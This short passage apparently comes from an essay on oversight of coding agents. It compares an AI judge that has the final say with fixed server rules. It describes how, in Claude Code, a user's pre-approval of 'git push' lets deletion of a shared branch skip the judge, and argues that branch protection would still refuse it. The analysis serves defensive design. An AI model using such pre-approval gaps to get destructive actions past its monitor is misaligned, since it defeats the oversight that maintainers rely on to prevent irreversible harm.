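Neither Wahi nor Anthropic reports a direct comparison between a judge with the final say and the same judge under fixed checks. But in Wahi's ordering, a fixed rule can refuse an action but never approve one over the judge's objection, so a pre-approval can't bypass the judge. In Claude Code it can, because a user's pre-approval of "git push" commands lets the deletion of a shared branch skip the judge. A server rule that protects important branches would refuse the deletion even if the agent, the judge or a tired user had approved it. A maintainer who wanted to delete the branch would have to lift the protection first.
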